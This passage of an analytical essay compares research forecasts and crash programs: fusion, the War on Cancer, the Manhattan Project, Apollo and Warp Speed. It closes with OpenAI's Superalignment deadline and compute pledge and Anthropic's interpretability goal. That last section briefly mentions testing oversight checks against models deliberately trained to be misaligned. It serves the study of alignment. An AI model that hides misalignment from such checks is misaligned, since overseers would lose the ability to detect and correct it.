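Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating. The last two rows support them, since the predicted wait for a first plant fell by ten years in a decade. Over the full 30 years, however, it fell by only a year and a half. A straight line fitted to the data shows the wait shrinking by 2.5 years per decade, but this trend is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). A curve that rises until the 2000s and then falls fits better.

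The data are also too rough to justify the decimal points. About a dozen of the 45 publications were repeating the joke, and Takeda and colleagues counted "always 50 years away" as an estimate of 50 years. They argue that a writer who quotes the joke probably shares the feeling behind it. Some of the recent low figures are company targets or earliest possible dates. For example, they recorded a forecast of eight years from a 2022 statement that most companies did not expect fusion to power any grid until the 2030s "at the earliest". Part of the recent optimism therefore comes from a change in who was making the statements, and Takeda himself co-founded a fusion company.

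The review does show that fusion forecasters did not keep making the same mistake. Between 1993 and 2013 they postponed the implied date by 29 years, after budgets had collapsed and ITER had stalled. They became more hopeful around the time NIF opened and private money arrived. Their forecasts seem to have followed the mood of the field, so the current optimism is hard to use as independent evidence. The current implied date of 2041 would be stronger evidence if forecasts made in 2033 still implied it.

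### Slow machines

Fusion researchers can learn some things only by building a large machine, which takes years. This may be why mistakes in the field last so long.

| Machine | Work began | First ran | Main result | Years from start to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR | 1976 | 1982 | 10.7 megawatts, 1994 | 18 |
| JET | 1978 | 1983 | 16 megawatts, 1997 | 19 |
| NIF | 1997 | 2009 | Gain of 1.5, 2022 | 25 |
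| ITER | 2007 | 2034 (planned) | Deuterium-tritium experiments, 2039 (planned) | 32 |

A physicist who joined the field when work on TFTR began could expect to see results from perhaps two such machines before retiring. The tokamak record for gain was set in 1997 and still stands. JET released more total energy in 2021 and 2023, in experiments designed to prepare for ITER, but the gains were only 0.33 and 0.37. If the designers of ITER have misjudged how a burning plasma behaves, they will find out more than 30 years after the partners agreed to build it.

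Once built, TFTR, JET and NIF each ran for 12 to 14 years before producing the result in the table, and faster construction would not have shortened that time. The tokamak teams delayed using tritium partly by choice. The NIF team needed the time to find out what was wrong, with a laser that fires a few times a day at most and is shared with weapons researchers.

Slow machines explain why errors in fusion forecasts took so long to correct, though they don't produce bad forecasts by themselves. Carlos Paz-Soldan, a Columbia physicist, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that the field was also funded at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history. With more money, governments could have built several machines at once and learned more in each decade. But ITER and NIF both got far more than their original budgets and were still very late.

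### Is private money speeding things up?

SPARC is the best test so far. On September 30, 2016, its last day of operation, MIT's Alcator C-Mod tokamak set a record for plasma pressure. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) presents that result as the start of the company's path. CFS existed by 2018 and had a working magnet by 2021. If SPARC starts in 2027, it will have taken about six years to build, compared with 27 years for ITER.

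TFTR and JET are better comparisons than ITER because they were much closer to SPARC in size. Public programs built them in five or six years. Private money has brought tokamak construction back to that late-1970s pace, which is faster than in the past three decades, with better magnets and a much higher target for gain. CFS could also save a lot of time after construction if it reaches a gain of 1 within a year or two of starting operation, instead of after a decade.

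Investors have also paid for many designs at once, which governments stopped doing in the 1980s. If one fails, others can continue. But the field learns less from a failure when the company keeps its results private, and a company that has promised investors a date has reasons to describe a failure as something else.

The largest risk is in the step from SPARC to ARC. ARC has to be under construction by the late 2020s to run in the early 2030s, so CFS is designing it before SPARC has produced any results. The 1976 planners also scheduled each machine to begin before they had learned much from the previous one. CFS can change the design if SPARC's results are unexpected, but that will delay ARC. Holdren worries that companies could instead keep to their dates by committing to designs that turn out to be dead ends.

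## How much extra research money buys, and how fast

Fusion researchers and cancer campaigners both argued that more money would bring results sooner. The two programs' histories can't settle this, because they don't show what larger budgets in the 1980s would have achieved. Economists have looked for cases in which funding changed suddenly, or for reasons that had little to do with how promising the science was. Extra money usually seems to produce extra research, but less than the size of the increase suggests, and the practical results often take years to appear.

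### How fast a field can absorb money

Most research spending goes to salaries. If a government raises its research budget faster than universities can train scientists, employers bid up the pay of existing scientists. If a budget spent entirely on salaries grows by 10% and pay rises by 4%, it buys only about 6% more work (1.10/1.04 ≈ 1.06).

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US survey data to show that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little work for the military, got no such raise, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a journalist's account of the study. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore unlikely to explain the result. Goolsbee concluded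 that the usual estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, so the real effect would be 67% to 77% of the estimate. Companies without government money also have to match the higher pay, so they can afford less research of their own.

Better pay should draw more students into a field over a decade or so. But the National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in four years, and the US fusion budget grew more than sixfold in six years, so at first both programs had to rely mostly on scientists who were already trained.

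The NIH budget surged similarly, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, calculate that it grew 76% after general inflation but only 66% after biomedical research inflation. Research had therefore become about 6% more expensive relative to other things, as Goolsbee's finding would suggest. Congress then almost stopped raising the budget, which by 2007 bought 10.9% less research than in 2004.

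The table combines first-time and experienced applicants for the NIH's main type of grant to individual scientists.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH budget | $14 billion | $27 billion | About $28 billion |
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate | 31% | 30% | 21% |

In 2006 the NIH had twice its 1998 budget but made slightly fewer of these awards, partly because grants run for several years and scientists who had won them during the boom were still drawing on the budget. Laboratories that had expanded also needed more money to keep going. The share of first-time winners who succeeded with their original proposal fell from 49% in 2003 to 28% in 2007. The others had to revise and resubmit, which Freeman and Van Reenen think delayed projects by perhaps a year.

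Young scientists would have had trouble even if the budget had kept up with inflation. Freeman and Van Reenen model the number of scientists each year as last year's number, minus those who leave, plus newcomers. In a field of 1,000 scientists where 5% leave each year, 50 newcomers keep the number steady. To double in five years by adding 200 people a year, the field needs 250 newcomers in the first year and 290 in the fifth. Once it has 2,000 scientists, it needs only 100 a year to stay at that size, so openings fall by two-thirds in a single year without any cuts. If the field takes 20 years to double, openings peak at about 148 and then fall by only a third.

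Rapid growth is also more disruptive. Opening five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number opened in a year, opening ten in one year causes 100 units of disruption, while opening two a year for five years causes 20. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend gradual increases. Their advice makes less sense for a government with a real deadline, which may reasonably accept the extra disruption.

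A research program whose funding stops and starts can lose people it has spent years training. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked university spending records to tax and earnings data. In laboratories that depended on a single major NIH grant, a funding interruption of more than 30 days made staff 3 percentage points (40%) more likely to end up not working in the United States.

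Recruiting from neighboring fields is quicker than training newcomers, but it is expensive. Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) found that when the NIH offered money for research on particular topics, scientists mostly applied if the topic was already close to their own work. Being in the top percentile for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). An earlier draft of Myers's paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a fairly small change in a scientist's direction required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

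However, Myers also found that the scientists who went after these targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Even so, a manager who needs several hundred specialists in a new subject within two years can't count on money to attract them.

### What the extra money produces

The effect of research money is hard to measure because governments give more to fields that already look promising. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, got around this by using a quirk in the NIH's rules. Specialists in a scientific field, such as cell signaling, rank the applications in that field. Each NIH institute then funds the applications for its own disease in order of rank until its money runs out. An application in the top 12% of its field is funded if the institute can afford the top 15%, but not if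 it can afford only the top 10%. So research areas with equally good applications get different amounts of money, partly by luck.

Azoulay and colleagues used these differences to estimate that an extra $10 million of NIH funding leads to 2.3 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. The estimate accounts for any company research that the public money displaces. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was for, so the history of imatinib, which owed something to research on mouse tumors, is less unusual than it seems.

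This is good evidence that public research money has practical results, but it doesn't show that a crash program would work. The extra money came from grants near the cutoff, so it probably had little effect on wages or the supply of scientists, whereas tripling a budget would affect both. A few patents are worth far more than the rest, so 2.3 patents might lead to an important drug or to nothing.

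The NIH doubling had less visible results. Biomedical publications from US laboratories grew steadily after 1999, without an obvious jump. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a comparison of scientists who narrowly won NIH grants with those who narrowly missed them, in which winning made only a small difference to how much they published, though those who missed out may have found money elsewhere. Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* likewise describes no "dramatic outpouring of high-quality research". But nobody knows how many papers scientists would have written without the doubling, and the number of papers is a poor measure of their quality.

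How agencies divide the money may matter as much as how much they have. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that dividing current research budgets better would raise scientific output as much as increasing those budgets by about 40% and dividing them in the usual way. They also found it difficult to predict which researchers have too much or too little money, so an agency would struggle to get the full benefit.

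Over several decades, many fields have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same pace of progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper defines research productivity as the yearly output of ideas divided by the number of researchers.

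For cancer, Bloom and colleagues measured output as the years of life gained each year from better survival. They multiplied the share of deaths that cancer causes, the years of life lost in an average cancer death and the percentage fall in cancer mortality. For example, the gain is 0.25 × 12 × 0.01 = 0.03 years per person, or 30 years per 1,000 people, if cancer causes a quarter of deaths, the average victim loses 12 years of life and cancer mortality falls by 1%.

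Their figures imply that the yearly gain was 2.9 times as large in 2006 as in 1975. Cancer publications grew 3.5-fold over that period, so by that measure research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2. Publications reporting clinical trials grew 14.1-fold, and by that measure productivity fell by a factor of 4.8. The result for all cancers therefore depends heavily on what counts as research effort. The result for breast cancer is worse, since publications grew nearly sixfold while the yearly gain shrank by more than a quarter.

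Bloom and colleagues calculated cancer mortality from five-year survival, so their cancer series also has the usual weaknesses of that measure. The yearly gain in the series peaked around 1990, when doctors were starting to use a blood test that finds many harmless prostate tumors.

Falling productivity over 30 years doesn't show what would happen if a government doubled a budget this year, because the totals are consistent with two explanations. If productivity fell because researchers made the easy discoveries first, doubling their number could still double the current pace. If it fell because many researchers were duplicating one another's work, doubling their number would achieve much less.

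New ideas also take a long time to reach patients. *The Long-run Impact of New Medical Ideas on Cancer Survival and Mortality* reports that five-year survival is strongly related to the novelty of ideas published 12 to 24 years earlier. The 23-year wait for the HPV vaccine falls within that range.

### Waiting for patients' outcomes

Part of the delay is time spent following patients. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials that published results in 2011. One tested a treatment for cancer that had spread. Researchers followed those patients for a median of about a year, and the trial took three years. The other tested a treatment for tumors that had not spread. Its patients lived much longer, so researchers followed them for a median of nine years, and the trial took 18 years. A private company paid for the short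 trial, and the National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file for one before trials begin. An 18-year trial would leave about two years to sell the drug without competition. Between 1973 and 2011, researchers ran nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread widely, which about 10% of patients survive for five years. They ran about 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, which about 70% survive for five years, and only about 500 on preventing cancer. Across types and stages, cancers with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher have 8.7% fewer trials.

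Two results suggest that the wait itself discourages companies from running trials for early cancers, and that a lack of good ideas for treatments isn't the only reason. Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign that a drug is working, so companies don't have to wait for deaths. Among those cancers, the ones with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. The link between higher survival and fewer trials was also weaker for publicly funded trials than for private ones. Budish and colleagues roughly estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of longer waits.

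A good surrogate endpoint shortens every trial that uses it, which a larger research budget may not do. But a drug can shrink tumors without helping patients live longer, so a trial that uses a bad surrogate can quickly reach the wrong conclusion.

### Paying to finish sooner

Economists call the extra cost of an earlier completion date the time-cost trade-off. In the 1960s Frederic Scherer gave three reasons costs rise as managers shorten a schedule. Each additional person on a task contributes less than the one before, managers have to try several approaches at once, and engineers start later steps before they have the results of earlier ones. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues later asked companies about actual innovations and found that faster development generally cost more.

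Suppose a program has five possible designs, each with a 30% chance of working, and each test takes two years and costs $100 million. Testing all five at once takes two years and costs $500 million. Testing them one at a time and stopping at the first success costs $277 million on average, but it takes an average of five and a half years and could take ten. Either way, the chance of finding at least one design that works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In the 1976 fusion plan, much of the high cost of saving the last three years came from extra machines like these. The calculation assumes that the designs fail for unrelated reasons. If they all depend on the same mistaken idea, testing five is hardly better than testing one.

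Starting a step early saves time only if the results it depends on turn out as expected. Suppose a machine costs $1 billion and takes five years to build, and an experiment that will show whether its design is right needs another three years. If engineers wait for the experiment, the machine is ready in eight years. If they start now and the design is right, it is ready in five. If the design is wrong, they have wasted about $600 million by the time they find out, and the corrected machine is still ready in year eight.

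The value of the bet depends on how confident the engineers can be in the design. If it has an 80% chance of being right, on average they save 2.4 years and waste $120 million, or $50 million per year saved. If it has a 20% chance, they save 0.6 years and waste $480 million, or $800 million per year saved. Each year saved costs 16 times as much in the second case, although the machine and the schedule are the same. So a rushed schedule that is affordable in engineering can be ruinously expensive when scientists don't yet understand the problem.

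### The limit from serial work

Adding people can't shorten a serial step, because the work can't begin until an earlier result arrives. Suppose one team would need *T* years for a whole project, and a share *s* of that time is serial. The remaining share, 1 − *s*, can be divided perfectly among *N* teams. The project then takes

*T* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*],

so the speed-up compared with one team is

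1 / [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*].

As *N* grows, (1 − *s*)/*N* shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches but never exceeds 1/*s*. If a quarter of the work is serial, no number of teams can finish more than four times as fast as one team. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors.

The table shows a project that would take one team 20 years, including five years of serial work that can't be split among teams. The last column assumes that the program pays every team until the project ends.

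| Teams | Years to finish | Speed-up | Team-years of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 2.3 | 35 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 65 |
| 100 | 5.15 | 3.9 | 515 |

Going from one team to two saves seven and a half years and adds five team-years of pay. Going from ten teams to 100 saves 16 months and adds 450 team-years of pay.

The formula can be too pessimistic because it treats the serial time as fixed. If better equipment halves the five serial years, ten teams finish in four years instead of six and a half. That saves nearly twice as much time as hiring 90 more teams. Money can also change the sequence. Testing five designs at once replaces up to five rounds of work with one, and starting construction early lets a program skip the wait if it has guessed the right design.

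Enrolling more patients can shorten a clinical trial, but only up to a point. Suppose a trial needs 300 deaths before statisticians can tell whether a treatment works, and 3% of the patients die each year. The trial takes about 12 years with 1,000 patients and about two with 5,000. But if the treatment starts to prevent deaths only after five years, the larger trial will end too early and show no benefit. That part of the wait comes from the disease, so enrolling more patients can't remove it.

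In other ways the formula is too optimistic. Teams have to coordinate, and some repeat each other's work, so the parallel part never divides perfectly. The formula also requires a complete list of the tasks, which researchers rarely have. When Livermore finished its laser in 2009, nobody had scheduled the 13 years it then took to reach ignition. An estimate of *s* made that year would have left out most of the serial work.

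### Telling which limit applies

More money can start new work within months when trained people and workable plans are available and lack only funding. This was the case when the government built a mirror machine at Livermore but never ran it, and in early 2026, when few cancer researchers could win grants.

When a field is short of people rather than money, extra money raises pay or goes to weaker projects because the best researchers already have as much as they can use. The cancer drug-testing program showed signs of this in the late 1950s. Unless AI systems can do some of the work, more money then helps only as fast as the field can train or attract researchers, which usually takes years. A field can also shift quickly between being short of people and being short of money. In 2003 the NIH had more money than its laboratories could easily absorb, but by 2006 it had too little for the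 laboratories it had enlarged.

Sometimes a program has enough money and people, but its researchers can't choose the next step until a result comes in. Managers can pay for faster tests, pursue several possibilities at once or proceed on a guess. None of this helps much when the next step depends on tools that nobody has invented yet, as it did for researchers studying the leukemia chromosome in the 1960s.

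## Why the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and covid-19 vaccines met their dates

Fusion and the War on Cancer are well known partly because they were late. Comparing them with three programs that delivered within a few years helps us avoid concluding that research missions always miss their dates, or blaming the delays on something successful missions also had. These programs are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; Apollo, which landed people on the Moon; and Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop and supply covid-19 vaccines.

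Choosing famous successes creates its own bias. The United States finished the Panama Canal in 1914, but an earlier French project had spent a similar amount there and gone bankrupt. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues mention the French failure under a table of large American missions in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. They compiled the table partly by asking an AI chatbot for important government projects with deadlines, which favors projects people remember. The table still includes the Strategic Defense Initiative, which cost $63 billion in 2023 dollars between 1984 and 1993 and never put a missile shield in space. That program had a clear goal, a large budget and a president's support, so those can't be enough for a mission to succeed.

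Of the three successes, only Apollo plainly met a public date. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy called for a landing before the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. The Manhattan Project's first estimate was $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project cost $2.2 billion. It tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany, the enemy it was racing, surrendered. Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. Vaccinations began on December 14, 2020, but companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

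### What they cost next to fusion

The table's figures are in 2008 dollars. The first three rows come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The fusion rows are approximate conversions of the budgets in Rowberg's history and the 1976 plan.

| Program | Total | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending |
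|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% |
| All federal energy technology research, 1975–80 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% |
| US magnetic fusion, 1978–98 | $12 billion | $0.6 billion | Under 0.1% |
| Logic V, the fastest path in the 1976 fusion plan | $53 billion | $4.1 billion | Never funded |

American fusion research received about a seventh as much money per year as the Manhattan Project and a twelfth as much as Apollo. Logic V would have cost about as much per year as the Manhattan Project, for more than twice as long. The government therefore never tried a crash program in fusion, and the lack of a fusion power plant doesn't show that such a program would have failed.

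The energy row suggests that money alone is not enough. In the late 1970s the government spent as much per year on energy technology as it had on Apollo, without a comparable result. It divided the money among many technologies, and officials wanted energy to be more diverse, commercially competitive and cleaner, goals that sometimes conflicted.

### The bomb: four ways to make the fuel

When the Manhattan Project began in 1942, physicists had known about nuclear fission for just over three years. They knew that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons that can split other nuclei, but nobody had run a reactor. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which chemists had made only in microscopic amounts.

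General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, pursued two bomb fuels before he knew which would be easier to produce. He funded three ways of separating uranium-235 from the slightly heavier atoms around it: bending the paths of charged atoms with magnets, pushing uranium gas through fine barriers, and using a difference in temperature. D'Souza and colleagues note that construction of the full-size plants began before testing was complete. Groves also built reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium. In 1945 engineers combined the once-competing separation methods by feeding partly enriched uranium from one plant into the next. At its peak in 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people.

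The largest scientific surprise came that year. Designers at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun, but the first reactor-made samples they received gave off too many stray neutrons. A gun takes around a thousandth of a second to bring the pieces together, so the neutrons would start the chain reaction early and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force.

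In July 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, gave up on the plutonium gun. He moved much of the staff to implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium within millionths of a second. A small group had been studying implosion since 1943, when it looked like an unlikely backup. Los Alamos successfully tested an implosion bomb about a year after the switch. The United States dropped the simpler uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima without a full test because its designers were confident it would work.

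The project could survive mistakes like this because it had almost no budget limit. It cost 15 times the first estimate of $148 million. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what the Congressional Research Service describes as essentially a "blank check", although they knew almost nothing about it. If it had been held to the first estimate, it would have failed, and historians might now use it as an example of scientists promising too much. The country also gave up democratic oversight of the project, and it is still cleaning up the radioactive waste at Hanford.

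### Apollo: a route chosen by calculation

In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, Craig Thompson, then the cancer center's president, repeated Spiegelman's objection to the Moon comparison, saying that NASA already had all the physics it needed. He was right about the physics, but the engineering was far from ready, as Americans had spent a total of 15 minutes in space when Kennedy set the date.

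Because the physics was known, NASA could compare routes to the Moon on paper, which Groves could not have done with his fuel plants. It considered sending one huge rocket straight to the Moon, assembling a spacecraft in orbit around the Earth, or sending a small lander that would rejoin its mother ship in orbit around the Moon. Engineers could calculate the weight and fuel for each, so NASA did not have to build all three to find out which was best. In 1962 it chose the lander, which needed a much smaller rocket than the direct flight.

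The program still cost $19.4 billion in the dollars of the time, a third of it for the Saturn V rockets. In 1966, its most expensive year, it took two-thirds of NASA's budget. Around 400,000 people worked on it in the mid-1960s, most of them employed by contractors.

NASA could test most of the parts separately and quickly. Engineers fired engines on the ground, and astronauts practiced docking in Earth orbit in 1966. To save time, managers tested all the Saturn V's stages together on its first launch, in November 1967, instead of adding one stage per flight, and the launch succeeded.

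Haste also did harm. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. NASA redesigned the spacecraft and did not launch a crew until October 1968. The program left NASA with a workforce it could not keep. Before the landing, The New Republic's *But What Comes After the Moon?* warned that 100,000 space workers would lose their jobs within a year unless the government approved another project. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972.

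### Warp Speed: factories before results

Warp Speed began on May 15, 2020, but much of the work it needed was already done. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. They knew which protein on the virus a vaccine should imitate and how to hold that protein in the right shape. Two of the vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. According to the Institute for Progress, that technology took decades to develop, and many of the researchers involved were not thinking about coronaviruses. Moderna gave its mRNA vaccine to a first volunteer in March, two months before Warp Speed began. The ten months usually given as the vaccine's development time therefore exclude most of the research.

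The government supported six vaccines, two of each of three types, because vaccines of the same type may fail for the same reason. D’Souza and colleagues show how much this matters, using estimates for 20 vaccines that were in development in 2020. The four most promising each had a 28.8% chance of success. If their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would work would be

1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴ = 74%.

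But three of the four used killed virus, which might not work against covid-19 at all, so the estimated chance was only 63.1%. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 65.8%, even though the mRNA vaccine was less likely to succeed on its own (21.6%). Backing all 20 gave 87.3%, but the last ten added only about five percentage points.

Companies normally wait for trial results before they pay for large-scale production. Warp Speed paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running, and accepted that it might have to throw some doses away. Most accounts put its budget at $18 billion, though some officials give $26 billion to $30 billion. By one estimate, the pandemic cost the United States $26 billion a day, so finishing one day sooner could cover the $18 billion.

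The vaccine trials produced clear answers quickly because so many people were catching the virus. In Pfizer's trial of about 44,000 people, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill with covid-19, compared with 8 in the vaccinated group, which was about the same size. The vaccine therefore prevented 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). The trial took less than four months to produce this result, while the trial of treatment for early prostate cancer that Budish and colleagues describe took 18 years.

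GAO found that companies ran some animal studies at the same time as human trials and combined or overlapped trial phases, but still collected early safety data from small groups before starting large trials. Money was less effective at speeding up production. Some manufacturers waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week, and they lacked factories and trained staff. The effort was also hard to sustain. Its scientific director left in February 2021, and the government was then slow to organize vaccines for new variants.

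### Nelson's question

The day before Apollo 11 launched, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a group of poor families to the launch site to protest against the cost. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, told him that poverty made Apollo "look like child's play", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*. In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could reach the Moon could not fix its inner cities. He was still working on that question in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011).

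Politics and money explain some of the difference. But Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, pointed out that doctors had learned to cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer while making much less progress against breast cancer, which many people wanted to cure. He thought the main reason was that people understand some problems better than others, and that this depends on how easily they can experiment. Knowledge grows fastest where researchers can change one thing, get a clear result soon and repeat it elsewhere.

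Schools are a bad place for such experiments. A teaching method that works in one classroom may fail in the next, partly because nobody can describe exactly what the first teacher did. The lasting effects also take years to appear. Lime juice, by contrast, is easy to describe and to give to sailors, so people could learn that it prevents scurvy long before anyone had discovered vitamins. Nelson concluded that spending heavily to improve practice is unlikely to succeed where understanding is weak, though he noted that scientists often make this argument out of self-interest.

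Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, add that the government was both the sole funder and the customer of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Each program had to produce one new capability, at almost any price, and was then finished. A fusion plant, by contrast, has to compete on price, and the cancer death rate depends partly on how many people smoke.

### Does a mission need finished science?

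Many people draw the simpler lesson that missions succeed when the science is already known. Vaccine development during the Second World War supports this view. D'Souza and colleagues describe how an American commission used research from the 1930s to develop a flu vaccine in less than two years. Crash programs against anthrax and other less understood diseases failed.

The bomb fits this rule only partly. Physicists knew why a bomb should work, but they discovered the problem with reactor-made plutonium two years into the project and had to develop implosion almost from scratch. Projects can also run late when the science is known. NASA planned to launch the Space Shuttle into orbit in 1978 but did so only in 1981, because of trouble with its engines and heat-resistant tiles. ITER's badly shaped vessel sections were a manufacturing problem, not a gap in plasma physics.

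HIV is harder to fit to the rule because it is one of the most closely studied viruses in the world. Yaqub (2015), in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, reports that HIV vaccine research was receiving almost $1 billion a year, more than American fusion ever averaged, but an effective vaccine still seemed far off. Drugs against HIV have been very successful. Yaqub's explanation is that dying patients were willing to try early drugs with severe side effects, so doctors could learn from treating them. Vaccines go to healthy people, who can't reasonably take such risks, and no animal gets the disease exactly as humans do.

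To check this explanation, Yaqub compared HIV with 33 other diseases, drawn partly at random from an official list to reduce the bias towards famous cases. He asked whether researchers could safely learn from infected people and whether they had a good animal model. For ten diseases, including HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, both answers were no, and each disease had either no vaccine or a weak one. Most of the other 24 have vaccines. The pattern is striking, but Yaqub sorted the diseases himself, and an animal model may look good partly because it led to a vaccine. Dengue, one of the ten, has since become a partial exception.

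Fast, reliable tests therefore seem to matter at least as much as finished theory. The leaders of all three successful missions also had evidence that the central idea worked before they committed most of the money. Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942, weeks before President Franklin Roosevelt gave final approval to build a bomb. An American had flown in space before Kennedy set his date, and Warp Speed's managers required good animal data or early trial results. Fusion researchers had no comparable evidence in 1955, when Bhabha made his forecast, and cancer campaigners in 1971 had such evidence mainly for leukemia and a few other uncommon cancers.

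Early evidence can mislead, however. One HIV vaccine protected some animals, but researchers had tested it against weak strains of the virus. The vaccine did not work at all in large human trials, which began around 1999.

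## Alignment research, 2023 to 2026: the dates that laboratories set

When OpenAI set a date for alignment research, it had much weaker early evidence than the leaders of the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Warp Speed had. On July 5, 2023, it announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it aimed to solve a central problem of alignment within four years. It cited promising preliminary experiments and "increasingly useful metrics for progress", but nobody could test the methods on the systems they were meant for, because those systems didn't exist.

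### Superalignment: four years to solve the problem

OpenAI thought superintelligent systems, far more capable than any human, could arrive before 2030. AI companies relied heavily on people to judge a model's answers and train it toward the better ones. That method works only while people can tell which answers are better, and OpenAI expected them to lose that ability.

The new team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike, planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to have such systems do the rest of the work. Before that, the team would need a training method in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. It would also need to search the trained model for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in its internal workings,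 and to test its checks by seeing whether they caught models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Much of this has to be done in order, since it would be reckless to hand alignment research to a system before checking that the system is itself aligned.

OpenAI's four-year deadline falls in July 2027. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success, so the date is a target rather than a forecast. OpenAI was also imprecise about what the team would finish, describing the goal at the start of the announcement as solving "this problem" and later as solving only its "core technical challenges".

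A footnote defined success more carefully, to include giving evidence and arguments that convince machine learning and safety researchers that the problem has been solved. OpenAI couldn't pass this test just by announcing that it had succeeded. But the test measures what experts believe, and OpenAI didn't specify which experts or how many had to agree. Experts can be wrong, as Cockcroft was about ZETA's neutrons, and in alignment no measurement would be sure to expose a similar mistake within months.

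### A fifth of the computers

OpenAI also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models. The words "to date" meant that the amount was based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, when it was much smaller, and would not grow with the company.

Suppose the company had 100 units of compute in 2023 and doubled its capacity every year. Over four years it would have 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in all. If the team got 20 units every year, its share would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, and it would receive 5.3% of the four-year total. If the promise meant 20 units over the whole four years, the team would receive only 1.3% of that total.

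OpenAI apparently never gave the team even the compute it had promised. Fortune (2024) reported this, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They spoke anonymously, and some may have had grievances, but Leike said publicly in May 2024 that the team had struggled to get computing power. He and Sutskever resigned that month, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it.

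Alignment research continued at OpenAI, and the company had always expected other teams to contribute. But the team and the promised compute were the main reasons to take the date seriously. If July 2027 passes without a solution, the missed date will be weak evidence of how hard the problem is, as it was for the 1976 fusion plan, which was underfunded.

### Interpretability by 2027

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, set a narrower goal in April 2025. He wanted Anthropic to be able to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027, as Gülen (2025) reported in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model until it performs well, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that people can't stop AI progress but can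 steer it.

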